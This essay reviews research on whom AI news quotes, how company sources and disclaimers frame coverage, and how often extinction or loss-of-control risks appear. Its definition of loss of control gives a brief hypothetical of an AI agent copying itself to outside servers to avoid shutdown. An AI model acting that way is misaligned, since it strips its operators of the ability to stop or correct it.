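# How news sources and "not the Terminator" disclaimers affect which AI risks the public takes seriously

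## The hypothesis and the ideas needed to test it

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) covers very different risks, from software that discriminates against job applicants to machines that people can no longer switch off. Few readers can check claims about these risks themselves, so they depend on journalists, who depend on the people they interview. Many of those people work for the companies that build AI. When a story discusses the more extreme dangers, the reporter or an interviewee often adds that real AI is nothing like *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity.

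One hypothesis is that reporters' reliance on people tied to AI companies, reinforced by "not the Terminator" disclaimers, steers coverage toward harms that are already here and away from scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Governments would then treat those scenarios as less urgent. Some critics believe almost the reverse, that company executives talk up human extinction because it makes their products sound powerful or draws attention away from what those products do now. The two views can't both be right about the average story, but each could be right about some companies or some years.

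Near-term harms are damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance, job loss or fraud. For example, a scammer might clone a daughter's voice and call her parents to ask for money. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, might copy itself to outside servers when its operators try to shut it down and keep running there. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Loss of control could lead to either, but so could a small group using AI to design a lethal virus, in which case the AI would be doing what its users wanted.

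This overlap complicates research, because many studies measure only existential risk while the hypothesis is about loss of control. A researcher who counts mentions of extinction will include the story about the virus but miss the one about the runaway agent, unless someone in it mentions extinction. Findings about how much coverage existential risk gets are therefore only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

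### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and it can break at any link.

The hypothesis starts with the people reporters quote. A company source is someone who works for a firm that builds or sells AI. An invested source is anyone with a stake in the product under discussion, including a professor who founded a start-up to sell it. If the hypothesis is right, company and invested sources should supply a large share of the quotations in AI stories. It would count against the hypothesis if most quotations came from independent academics, officials and campaigners.

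The choice of sources must then change what the article stresses. Stories that rely on company sources should devote less space to loss of control than comparable stories that rely on other sources. They may also more often include the stock disclaimer that real AI risk is different from film plots. If the two sets of stories look the same, this link fails. If the company-led stories contain more talk of extinction, that supports the rival view. Stories can be hard to compare, since a report on a new phone and a report on a Senate hearing differ in many ways besides their sources.

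The hypothesis also requires that news coverage affect what readers worry about. People who read an article about near-term harms, or one with the disclaimer in it, should come away less worried about loss of control than people who read something else. If they come away equally worried, or more worried because the disclaimer made them think of The Terminator, then newsroom habits don't have the effect the hypothesis requires, though they may still be bad journalism.

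Last, people's belief in a risk has to make it a political priority. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person or government thinks need dealing with, and people can worry about an issue without ranking it high. Someone may tell a pollster that runaway AI is terrifying but still want the government to tackle rents first. If this link holds, then after concern about loss of control falls, voters should name it as important less often and legislatures should spend less time on it. It would be evidence against the link if governments acted on loss of control while the public ignored it, or if public worry rose for years with no political result.

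### Why some sources get in

The main ideas about news sources come from studies of politicians, police and press offices, so each needs some adjusting to fit AI.

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Bennett proposed that mainstream journalists "index" the range of voices in the news to the range of views in government debate, so that outsiders get a respectful hearing mainly when officials have begun to voice similar opinions. He tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the Nicaraguan contras. He also recounted that the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw, when challenged about the media's neglect of El Salvador, asked in frustration what journalists could have done once Congress fell silent. Bennett limited the hypothesis to everyday coverage in leading national outlets, and he expected the range of voices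 to widen when officials are in disarray.

Indexing partly competes with the company-source hypothesis when applied to AI. Under indexing, loss of control should enter the news when legislators start arguing about it and drop out when they stop, whatever the companies say. Treating the heads of AI companies as the "officials" of their field would be a stretch, because Bennett's argument was about elected government.

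The idea of primary definers comes from *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British panic over mugging by Stuart Hall and his co-authors. *The Journalist, Folk Devil* (Lashmar, 2013) explains that the media let powerful institutions define an issue first, and that this definition limits the later debate. Anyone who departs from it is accused of "not addressing the problem". If company researchers define AI risk first, as biased data, a scientist who raises runaway systems seems off topic. In the same way, if the first definition is extinction, someone who raises biased hiring software seems petty.

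Lashmar, who was a reporter for many years before becoming an academic, doubts the theory. He writes that journalists start from stories and rarely know where a story will lead, and that theorists have almost never consulted journalists. He grants that press and state sometimes collude, but thinks this "always needs to be proved". The AI hypothesis can survive this objection because it requires only habit and deadlines, not collusion.

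Deadlines are central to the idea of information subsidy, which Oscar Gandy put forward in 1982. Press offices give newsrooms ready-made material, which makes news cheaper to produce and spreads the press office's message. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) traced the origins of 2,207 domestic news items in five British national newspapers over two weeks and found that nearly one in five came wholly or mainly from public relations material. Their companion article, *Four Rumours and an Explanation* (2008), added that business supplied 38 percent of the public relations material the papers used, against 11 percent from charities and other non-governmental organisations.

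Other evidence suggests that reporters depend less on press releases. *Subsidizing the news?* (2018), an automated comparison of 4,455 press releases with ten years of Dutch news, found that one in ten newspaper articles originated in a release. Reporters did not routinely copy and paste, and the share did not grow over time. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*, a study of an Indianapolis station in 1987, found that editors kept fewer than a quarter of the releases and similar material they received. They kept items from non-profit organisations and interest groups most often, and those from business and government least often. One local station in the 1980s is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that corporate press offices always get the coverage they want.

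### From the page to the public

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that one reading of it comes to mind first. In the standard account, *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes four things a frame can do: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In a bias frame for AI, the problem might be unfair decisions, the cause careless use of data, and the remedy a duty on vendors to audit their products. In a loss-of-control frame, the problem might be systems nobody can stop, the cause a race between companies, and the remedy a halt in development. Entman lists stock phrases and sources of information among the signs of a frame in a text, so both the Terminator remark and the choice of interviewee qualify.

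Entman's best-known example is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent did. We should not expect a disclaimer in the ninth paragraph of a news story to have such a large effect. Kahneman and Tversky reworded identical options and asked for an immediate choice, whereas a news frame emphasises some facts over others and reaches people who already have opinions. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text may not influence its audience.

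Agenda-setting is the effect by which more news coverage of an issue makes people think it more important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) describes how Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on, and measured how much space and prominence the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly.

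Later results are less consistent. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs reports that most comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's show correlations of +.50 or better, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But the correlation was only +.39 in a mayoral election in a Japanese city, and saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not change the US public's priorities at all. McCombs attributes such differences to people's need for orientation, and says the news influences priorities most among those who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. In one set of results, the correlation for television news was +.05 among people with a low need for orientation and +.55 among those with a high one.

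Agenda-setting theory could predict either a strong or a weak effect of coverage on concern about loss of control. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) conclude that agenda-setting is clearest for issues that do not touch most people's lives directly, such as foreign policy, and few people have direct experience of an AI escaping human control. Coverage should then matter more for loss of control than for job loss, which people can see at work. But if readers find the whole subject irrelevant, McCombs's account implies that coverage will hardly register. Weiss also points out that a war or an earthquake can push an issue up the media's, the public's and the government's agendas at once, without any of them influencing the others. A serious AI accident could likewise raise coverage and public concern together, even if the coverage did not cause the concern.

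### Content analyses and survey experiments

In a content analysis, researchers sample articles and code each one by fixed rules, such as whether it quotes a company source or mentions loss of control. Other people can check the resulting counts. These counts can show what newspapers print, but not how readers interpret it. They also cannot easily show why an article was written as it was. A reporter who has already decided to write about a product launch will call the company, so the topic may have determined the source rather than the reverse.

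The count is meaningful only if coders agree with one another, and raw agreement overstates how well they do. Suppose two coders each mark 10 out of 100 articles as mentioning loss of control, but only 5 of these are the same articles. They agree on 90 articles, but two people marking 10 articles each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is poor. Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way and can be used with more than two coders. Researchers usually trust scores above about 0.8 and treat those between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. This correction matters more for rarer themes.

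A regression coefficient is the estimated change in an outcome when one factor rises by one unit and the other factors in the model stay the same. For example, if the outcome is the percentage of an article's text on loss of control and the factor is whether the article quotes a company source, a coefficient of −4 means that articles with such a source give the theme four percentage points less space on average, after adjusting for factors such as outlet and year. The range of values that fit the data extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and if it includes zero, there may be no relation. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use logistic regression and report an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, which lowers a 50 percent chance to 33 percent and a 10 percent chance to about 5 percent. With observational data, these numbers describe only associations,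 however many other factors the model includes.

Survey experiments test cause and effect directly. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, such as the same article with and without the disclaimer, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the texts. The setting is artificial, though. Respondents read something they might have scrolled past, they answer minutes later, and their views have already been shaped by years of news and films.

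Cohen's d expresses such a difference in a common unit by dividing the gap between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If average worry on a seven-point scale differs by 0.3 between groups and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When d is 0.2, a random member of the more worried group outscores a random member of the other only about 56 percent of the time. Researchers need close to 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so failing to find an effect of a disclaimer in a small study does not show that there is none.

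### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

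The extinction statement was unusual because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all chief executives. University scientists also signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Meta's leaders did not sign, so the companies were divided even then. The release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which measures worry rather than salience.

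The May sentence was easy for reporters to use because it was short enough to print whole, had famous signatories, and made a comparison with nuclear war. It was an information subsidy, though from a non-profit. An open letter that March, with more than 1,000 signatures, had demanded a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The May sentence asked for no particular measure, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

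Objections came the same day. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) contrasted "obvious effects" such as misinformation with "science fictionish possibilities", and asked why people who feared their own technology kept releasing it. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft and energy use. A related, testable claim is the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces concern about near-term harms.

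Both camps have since returned to the statement. Those who think companies inflate talk of extinction can point to Altman and Hassabis among the signatories, while those who think the warning is independent can point to Bengio and Russell. The statement doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so it gives neither camp much evidence about loss of control, and a poll that borrows its wording measures concern about existential risk. Content analysts also have to decide whether to code Geoffrey Hinton as a company source, because he signed as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto but had left Google only weeks before.

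## Whom reporters quote on AI, and how it changes the article

In each of the main counts of sources in AI news since 2018, people who work for companies are the largest group. Their share ranges from a third to two thirds, partly because newspapers differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Counts from 2018 to 2026

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's centre for the study of journalism, examined 760 articles on AI published over eight months in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about a new company product, announcement or initiative. The subjects included smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.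 Industry supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, while academics supplied about 17 percent. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by roughly six to one.

Industry's one-third share of sources is the largest but well short of a majority, and it grows when academics with industry affiliations are included. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), much the same team counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States up to September 2019. The 49 scholars with an industry affiliation made up 16 percent of the 300 and received 64.8 percent of the news mentions, but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. The researchers found no statistically significant relation between how often scholars were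 cited by their peers and how often the press mentioned them.

The Institute estimated by regression that scholars with an industry affiliation received 34.6 times as many mentions as other scholars in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, though both estimates are very uncertain. Dividing mentions by the number of scholars gives smaller ratios. In Britain, 20 affiliated scholars shared 56.6 percent of the mentions and the other 130 shared the rest, so affiliated scholars received about 8 times as many per head. The United States ratio is about 11. These averages don't show how few scholars reporters relied on. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70 percent of all mentions, and more than half of the scholars received none.

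If reporters in the 2018 British study chose their academics in the same way, company people and company-affiliated academics together made up about 43 percent of the study's sources instead of 33 percent. This estimate is rough because reporters also call scholars far outside the top 150.

Canadian newspapers relied on a similarly small group. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021, in which Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. Hawking was famous for warning that AI could end the human race, which is evidence against the view that narrow sourcing shuts out the extreme risks. Social scientists, who would have been more likely to talk about work and discrimination,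 were missing from the coverage.

*The New York Times* had the highest share of company sources. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) sampled its AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted, and 61 percent of those mentioned, worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining third of those quoted included academics, officials and campaigners. Barakat's fuller report, *Selective Perspectives*, found that 6 percent of the people quoted came from civil society groups.

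Barakat also looked at how the newspaper labelled its sources. In stories about what a technology could do, the "experts" were typically company insiders. The newspaper described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert", and it tended to cast people from universities and non-profits as sceptics whatever they were arguing. This resembles Stuart Hall's idea of primary definers, because the label determines whose account of AI is treated as normal. Barakat gives only a handful of examples of this labelling and no count, so the finding is weaker than her percentages. Her sample also covers one newspaper for one quarter, and a single lawsuit or launch can dominate a quarter's coverage.

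The newest figures come from CARMA, a firm that monitors the media for public relations departments. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets and found that chief executives account for 43 percent of the main commentator groups. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles from 45 national markets in the first half of 2026. Its chart shows chief executives at 30 percent, other senior executives at 25 percent, regulators at 22 percent, academics at 14 percent, and non-governmental organisations and think tanks at 3 percent. Its summary puts chief executives at almost half, which fits the chart only if that figure includes some of the other executives.

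Sanchis's categories include executives of any company, so a bank's chief executive explaining how AI will cut costs counts alongside Sam Altman. The figures therefore overstate how often reporters quote AI developers. They may also understate it in another way, because all ten places in her separate ranking of individual voices went to technology executives. Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took three quarters of the total between them. The ranking doesn't show what these executives say about extinction, but Amodei's share jumped in a half-year when he was publicly warning about catastrophic risks.

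These numbers don't show that the companies' share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the unit of counting, the outlets and the countries all changed. If one story about a launch quotes the chief executive, the product manager and a professor, company people make up 67 percent of those quoted. If a researcher counts articles instead, 100 percent of that sample cites industry and 100 percent cites academia. Still, the same group comes first in every count, and campaigners are nearly absent.

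Regulators' share, 22 percent, appears to have changed the most since 2018, when government sources were a sixth as common as industry ones. Some of that change must come from differences in method. Still, under Bennett's indexing hypothesis, we would expect more varied voices by 2026, when many more officials were arguing about AI.

### Why reporters call the companies

Suppose a company releases a new AI model at ten in the morning. Its press office has already sent out an announcement that quotes the chief executive twice. A reporter has to file her story by two. Hardly anyone outside the company has used the model, so she interviews the company's head of product, then calls a professor who gave her a clear answer last month and who works two days a week at another AI company. By evening, a dozen websites have rewritten her story, quoting the same three people.

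Each step has its own ordinary reason, and researchers have some evidence for each.

Reporters need a peg, an event that gives them a reason to run a story today. AI companies regularly supply one by launching products, and they choose the dates. CARMA found that optimism in 2025 coverage spiked around model launches, big conferences and large investment announcements, but did not last between them. A danger that has not happened yet provides no peg unless somebody creates an event about it, as the organisers of the March 2023 pause letter did.

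The company also controls access to the system the story is about. One Canadian journalist asked Dandurand and his co-authors who could be better to talk to about AI than "the one who is actually making it". That is a fair question for a story about how a system works, but less so for one about whether it is safe, because the maker then has the most to lose as well as the most knowledge.

Independent experts are harder for reporters to reach. For *From Hype to Reality*, Fermiano and Goerg (2025) surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports reporting, and interviewed 12 specialists. The paper's list of obstacles to balanced coverage includes the industry's secrecy, economic pressure, corporate influence, technical complexity and limited access to independent experts, whom reporters may not know how to find or have the money to reach. The journalists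 volunteered for the survey, and the Center runs a programme for reporters who investigate AI, so the respondents probably worry more about company influence than the average reporter does.

Time pressure also affects whom reporters quote. British technology journalists told the Reuters Institute that tabloids and web-only outlets set them regular traffic targets, which pushes them toward reliable subjects and sources who answer quickly. One said that broadcasters find somebody with "a plausible manner" and stick with them for too long. Another, at a tabloid, admitted to taking quotations from other outlets' articles and rewording the material around them, and described this as close to stealing. Such reuse would help explain why ten scholars received most of the mentions, since a scholar who has been quoted once is much easier to quote again.

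Press offices save reporters still more time, and the large technology companies have big ones. One journalist estimated receiving an email that mentioned AI at least once a day. Some of the journalists the Institute interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the companies' effort.

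The professor in the example is the hardest source to judge from outside, because readers will assume that someone with a university title is independent. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, traced who ran and funded AI research in the province and described "a tightly knit network" of a few researchers and entrepreneurs who advised governments, received public money and sat on one another's boards. In 2018 and 2019, 20 researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio led, won research chairs funded largely by the federal government. Nine of them also had a tie to a company, such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Samsung or the start-up Element AI, not counting occasional consulting. The study did not count quotations, but a reporter who called one of the 20 at random would have had nearly an even chance of reaching someone with a company tie.

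A company affiliation may not be what gets academics into the news. Companies hire prominent academics, so a scholar whom reporters already liked to quote may have ended up at DeepMind for that reason, and the Reuters Institute makes the same point about the correlation it found. The result for readers is similar either way, because the familiar professor now has an employer with an interest in the answer.

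These habits favour people who are easy to reach, whatever those people want to say. Bengio is the clearest case. Journalists called him constantly when he was one of Canada's main advocates of AI, and they called him again when he signed the pause letter in 2023. This time, their reliance on a small circle of insiders brought loss of control into the news. Dandurand and colleagues complained that the resulting stories centred on alarming visions of the future and overshadowed racism, worker exploitation and disinformation.

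### What happens when only the seller speaks

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied whether articles that quote different kinds of sources also differ in other ways. Their sample was 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that had AI in the title or first paragraph. All appeared between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was generally above 0.80.

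The coders recorded whether an article presented benefits of AI, costs of AI or both, and which dominated. They counted any difficulty, risk or drawback as a cost, so the category includes both remarks that a chatbot is clumsy and warnings about mass surveillance. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles, costs in 37 percent, and neither in the remaining 17 percent.

The study's new approach was to look for invested sources, including university researchers, instead of only noting each person's employer. By that measure, 167 of the 208 articles (80 percent) cited at least one invested source, and 52 cited only invested sources. The article counts come from multiplying the published percentages by the size of each group.

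| Whom the article cites | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate | Neither | Benefit articles per cost article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 37 (71.2%) | 11 (21.2%) | 4 (7.7%) | 3.4 |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 53 (46.1%) | 37 (32.2%) | 25 (21.7%) | 1.4 |
| No invested source | 41 | 5 (12.2%) | 29 (70.7%) | 7 (17.1%) | 0.17 |

The last column gives the odds of benefit over cost framing. Among articles that quote only invested people, 37 use benefit framing and 11 use cost framing, or 3.4 to 1. Among those that quote no invested person, the split is 5 to 29, or 0.17 to 1. The odds ratio is about 19.5, which is very large for this sort of research. The counts are small, though, especially the five, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to about 62.

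The bottom row is also hard to compare with the others because it includes articles that cite no source, many of them presumably opinion columns whose tone comes from the columnist. Comparing the top two rows is a better way to judge the effect of adding other voices. The odds ratio between them is 3.4 divided by 1.4, or about 2.3, with an interval from just above 1 to about 5, which only just excludes no difference. Articles that add an uninvested voice tend to be less rosy, but the difference is far smaller than in the headline figures.

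Articles citing other kinds of source differed in the ways one might expect. Benefits dominated in 51 percent of the 155 articles that cited someone from a company, and in 43 percent of the 134 that cited a researcher or engineer outside a company. Costs dominated in 56 percent of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, and in 63 percent of the 35 that cited a politician or official. Only eight articles cited activists, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

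Articles that cited only invested sources were also almost four times as likely to suggest that things would get better as articles that cited only uninvested sources. The grandest language, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire, usually appeared in a sentence or two attributed to someone developing the product. Across all the articles, disappointment with AI was more common than hype. Readers in 2021 and 2022 were more likely to learn that IBM's Watson had failed to live up to its promise than that AI would transform human life.

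### Whether the source is the cause

Vicsek and her co-authors conclude that the sources an article cites influence its framing. The data are consistent with that, but also with sources having no effect.

Articles that quote only the company could emphasize benefits more often even if the choice of sources had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 stories about product launches and 100 about controversies, benefits dominate in 80 of the launch stories and 20 of the controversy stories, regardless of whom the reporter quotes. Reporters quote only the company in 70 of the launch stories, because it's the company's event, and in 10 of the controversy stories. Benefits will then dominate in 58 of the 80 company-only articles, or 72.5 percent, and in 42 of the other 120, or 35 percent, a gap of 37.5 points that comes entirely from the type of story.

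This is a serious possibility, given the British finding that nearly 60 percent of articles were about company news. Companies may also avoid stories they expect to dislike. If a firm refuses to comment on an investigation into its software, the article's critical angle is the reason it has no invested source, not the result. Researchers could learn more by comparing different outlets' reports of the same launch, or by coding the type of event and looking for a gap within each type.

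Differences between newspapers can explain at most about half of the 59-point gap between articles with only invested sources, where benefits dominated in 71 percent, and articles with none, where they dominated in 12 percent. The *Wall Street Journal* writes for investors and may well rely more on companies, so the apparent effect of sources might really be an effect of the newspaper. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of *Journal* articles, 38 percent of *New York Times* articles and 29 percent of *Washington Post* articles. In the most extreme case, every article with only invested sources came from the *Journal* and every article with none came from the *Post*. If sources made no difference within a paper, benefits would then dominate in about 58 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second, a gap of only 29 points. The rest of the gap has to come from sources, subjects or the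 type of article.

Journalists also add to what invested people tell them. Costs still dominated in 11 of the 52 articles that cited only such people, and on close reading Vicsek and colleagues found that the writers had put in their own criticisms. At *The New York Times*, 38 percent of these articles emphasised costs, against 7 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*. Only 11 articles across three papers emphasised costs, so the percentages could easily have been different in another year. Even so, a reporter who knows the subject can apparently provide some of the criticism that an independent source would.

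A newsroom's general habits probably affect the tone of its AI coverage more than its choice of interviewees does. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had two language models identify each story's moral and rate its tone. North American coverage of AI was the most cautionary, but North American coverage was negative in general. Their regression predicted a negative tone for 33 percent of North American articles about AI and 41 percent of those about other topics, while at most 15 percent of AI articles in the other regions were negative. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for tone.

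This is a useful check on the source counts, because the period covers the months in which *The New York Times* drew two thirds of its quoted people from commercial technology. The press can evidently be cautionary even when it relies heavily on company voices. But Piper and Pearman did not code sources, and AI's gentler treatment than other subjects could be because company voices soften coverage a little or because much AI news is business news.

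Reviews of the wider research find more positive coverage. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a survey of 30 published studies, which found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute at the time, reports that many people in the industry complain privately of relentless stories about "killer robots". He accepts that such stories exist but thinks the research suggests that coverage is industry-led and often uncritical. Most of the 30 studies predate the surge of interest in chatbots.

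Company influence may also not show up on a scale that runs from benefits to costs. In a study summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than critics had alleged, but a recurring assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable even though its course is uncertain. Magalhães argues that reporters served the big technology companies by adopting this assumption. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. An article could therefore be alarming and still suit a company, provided it never raised the option of not building AI. Its frame would omit the halt to development that many people worried about loss of control ask for, which in Entman's terms is a remedy.

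### Benefits are not near-term harms

The hypothesis requires company sources to steer articles toward near-term harms and away from loss of control. Vicsek and her co-authors instead found that sources with a stake in AI tend to appear in articles about its benefits. Coverage of benefits competes for space with coverage of every kind of risk.

An independent writer might give six paragraphs of a ten-paragraph article to risks, with five on bias and privacy and one on systems escaping control. If relying on the company halved the space for risks without changing the mix, bias and privacy would drop to two and a half paragraphs and loss of control to half a paragraph, which is still a sixth of the risk coverage. Readers would come away with a more positive view of AI in general. The hypothesis would hold only if relying on the company cut coverage of loss of control by a larger proportion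 than coverage of bias and privacy.

The list of risk types gives some idea of what the newspapers did cover.

| Cost mentioned | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| Shortcomings of the technology | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
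| Unforeseen risk, or a "run-away train" | 9% |
| Other | 14% |

The most common complaint by far was that AI didn't work well enough. This is hardly a near-term harm like bias or fraud, and it makes loss of control harder to believe in, because readers who have just learned that today's systems are clumsy have little reason to fear losing control of them. The category closest to loss of control is the "run-away train", which also covers any other unforeseen danger. A few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Surprisingly, only five mentioned fear of mass unemployment.

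The choice of sources may have had little to do with that thin coverage. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present, mainly on existing products. News is mostly about what has already happened, so scenarios set years ahead are less likely to be covered, whoever the reporter quotes. Words such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and the articles that used them were usually criticising them as hype. Sources with a stake in AI were the ones who talked about the future, and they described a pleasant one.

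If reporters quoted fewer company people, loss of control might still get no more coverage unless they also called the scientists who study it. In an example from Barakat, *The New York Times* reported in early 2024 that unnamed academics and civil society groups were worried about tools that kill jobs, spread disinformation and disrupt elections, all near-term harms. Fermiano and Goerg, whose specialists came mostly from digital rights, ethics and policy, want less sensationalism so that journalists can return to "immediate and tangible impacts" such as algorithmic bias. If newsrooms took this advice, they would quote company people less and cover near-term harms more.

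After a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, *The Washington Post* printed two opinion pieces in June 2022 that moved readers in opposite directions on the risk of losing control of AI. On 15 June the columnist Christine Emba wondered whether people might have "spawned something we cannot govern". Two days later Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both led Google's ethical AI team, called such talk a distraction and told the media to concentrate on holding power to account. None of the three worked for Google at the time, so classifying sources by whether they worked for a company would not have distinguished the two pieces.

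A proper test would record who speaks and which risks come up in each article, then compare the mix of risks in company-led and other stories. Vicsek and colleagues coded both but do not report risk types by kind of source. Their sample was probably too small to settle the question. The "run-away train" appeared in nine percent of the 208 articles, which is 18 or 19. If it had appeared equally often whoever was speaking, four or five of those would have been articles with only invested sources. If company influence had halved that number, the difference would have been about two articles.

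## Which AI risks the news covers

About one in fourteen news articles that describe harms or risks from AI mentions a threat to the survival of humanity or civilisation, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which sorted articles from 27 countries. The same researchers published a six-country study that year using a different set of risk categories. Both samples are far larger than the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded. Neither of the larger studies recorded whom the articles quoted, so they can show what the press covers but not why.

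### How the 27-country study sorted articles

The team searched a database of online news for 41 AI-related terms and kept English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. Paywalls and dead links cut the sample to 42,853 articles, nearly half of them North American. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

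Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, starting from an existing classification based on 8 government and 16 company policies. That classification had no category for existential risk, so they added one, along with 15 others. They agreed almost perfectly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o then gave each of the remaining summaries one category, and the researchers merged the categories into 12 groups. They reported shares only for the six groups that GPT-4o recognised reliably.

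| Risk group | Examples | All 27 countries | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, lost creativity | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, sexual images, violent material | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
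| Existential | Extinction, collapse of civilisation | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

One article can appear in several rows. The sixth group, environmental harm, was only 1.9 percent overall. Existential risk was also 9.0 percent in the Middle East and was lowest in Africa.

The percentages are shares of the articles that report something bad about AI. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 AI articles.

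GPT-4o probably overcounted existential summaries slightly. In the hand-sorted sample, it found 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had marked as existential, but it also included about 12 that they had put in other categories. If it made the same errors throughout, the true share is nearer 6 percent than 7. The published instructions also mistakenly pair the label "existential threats" with a definition about unequal access to AI. GPT-4o must have relied mostly on the label, since it matched the researchers so often.

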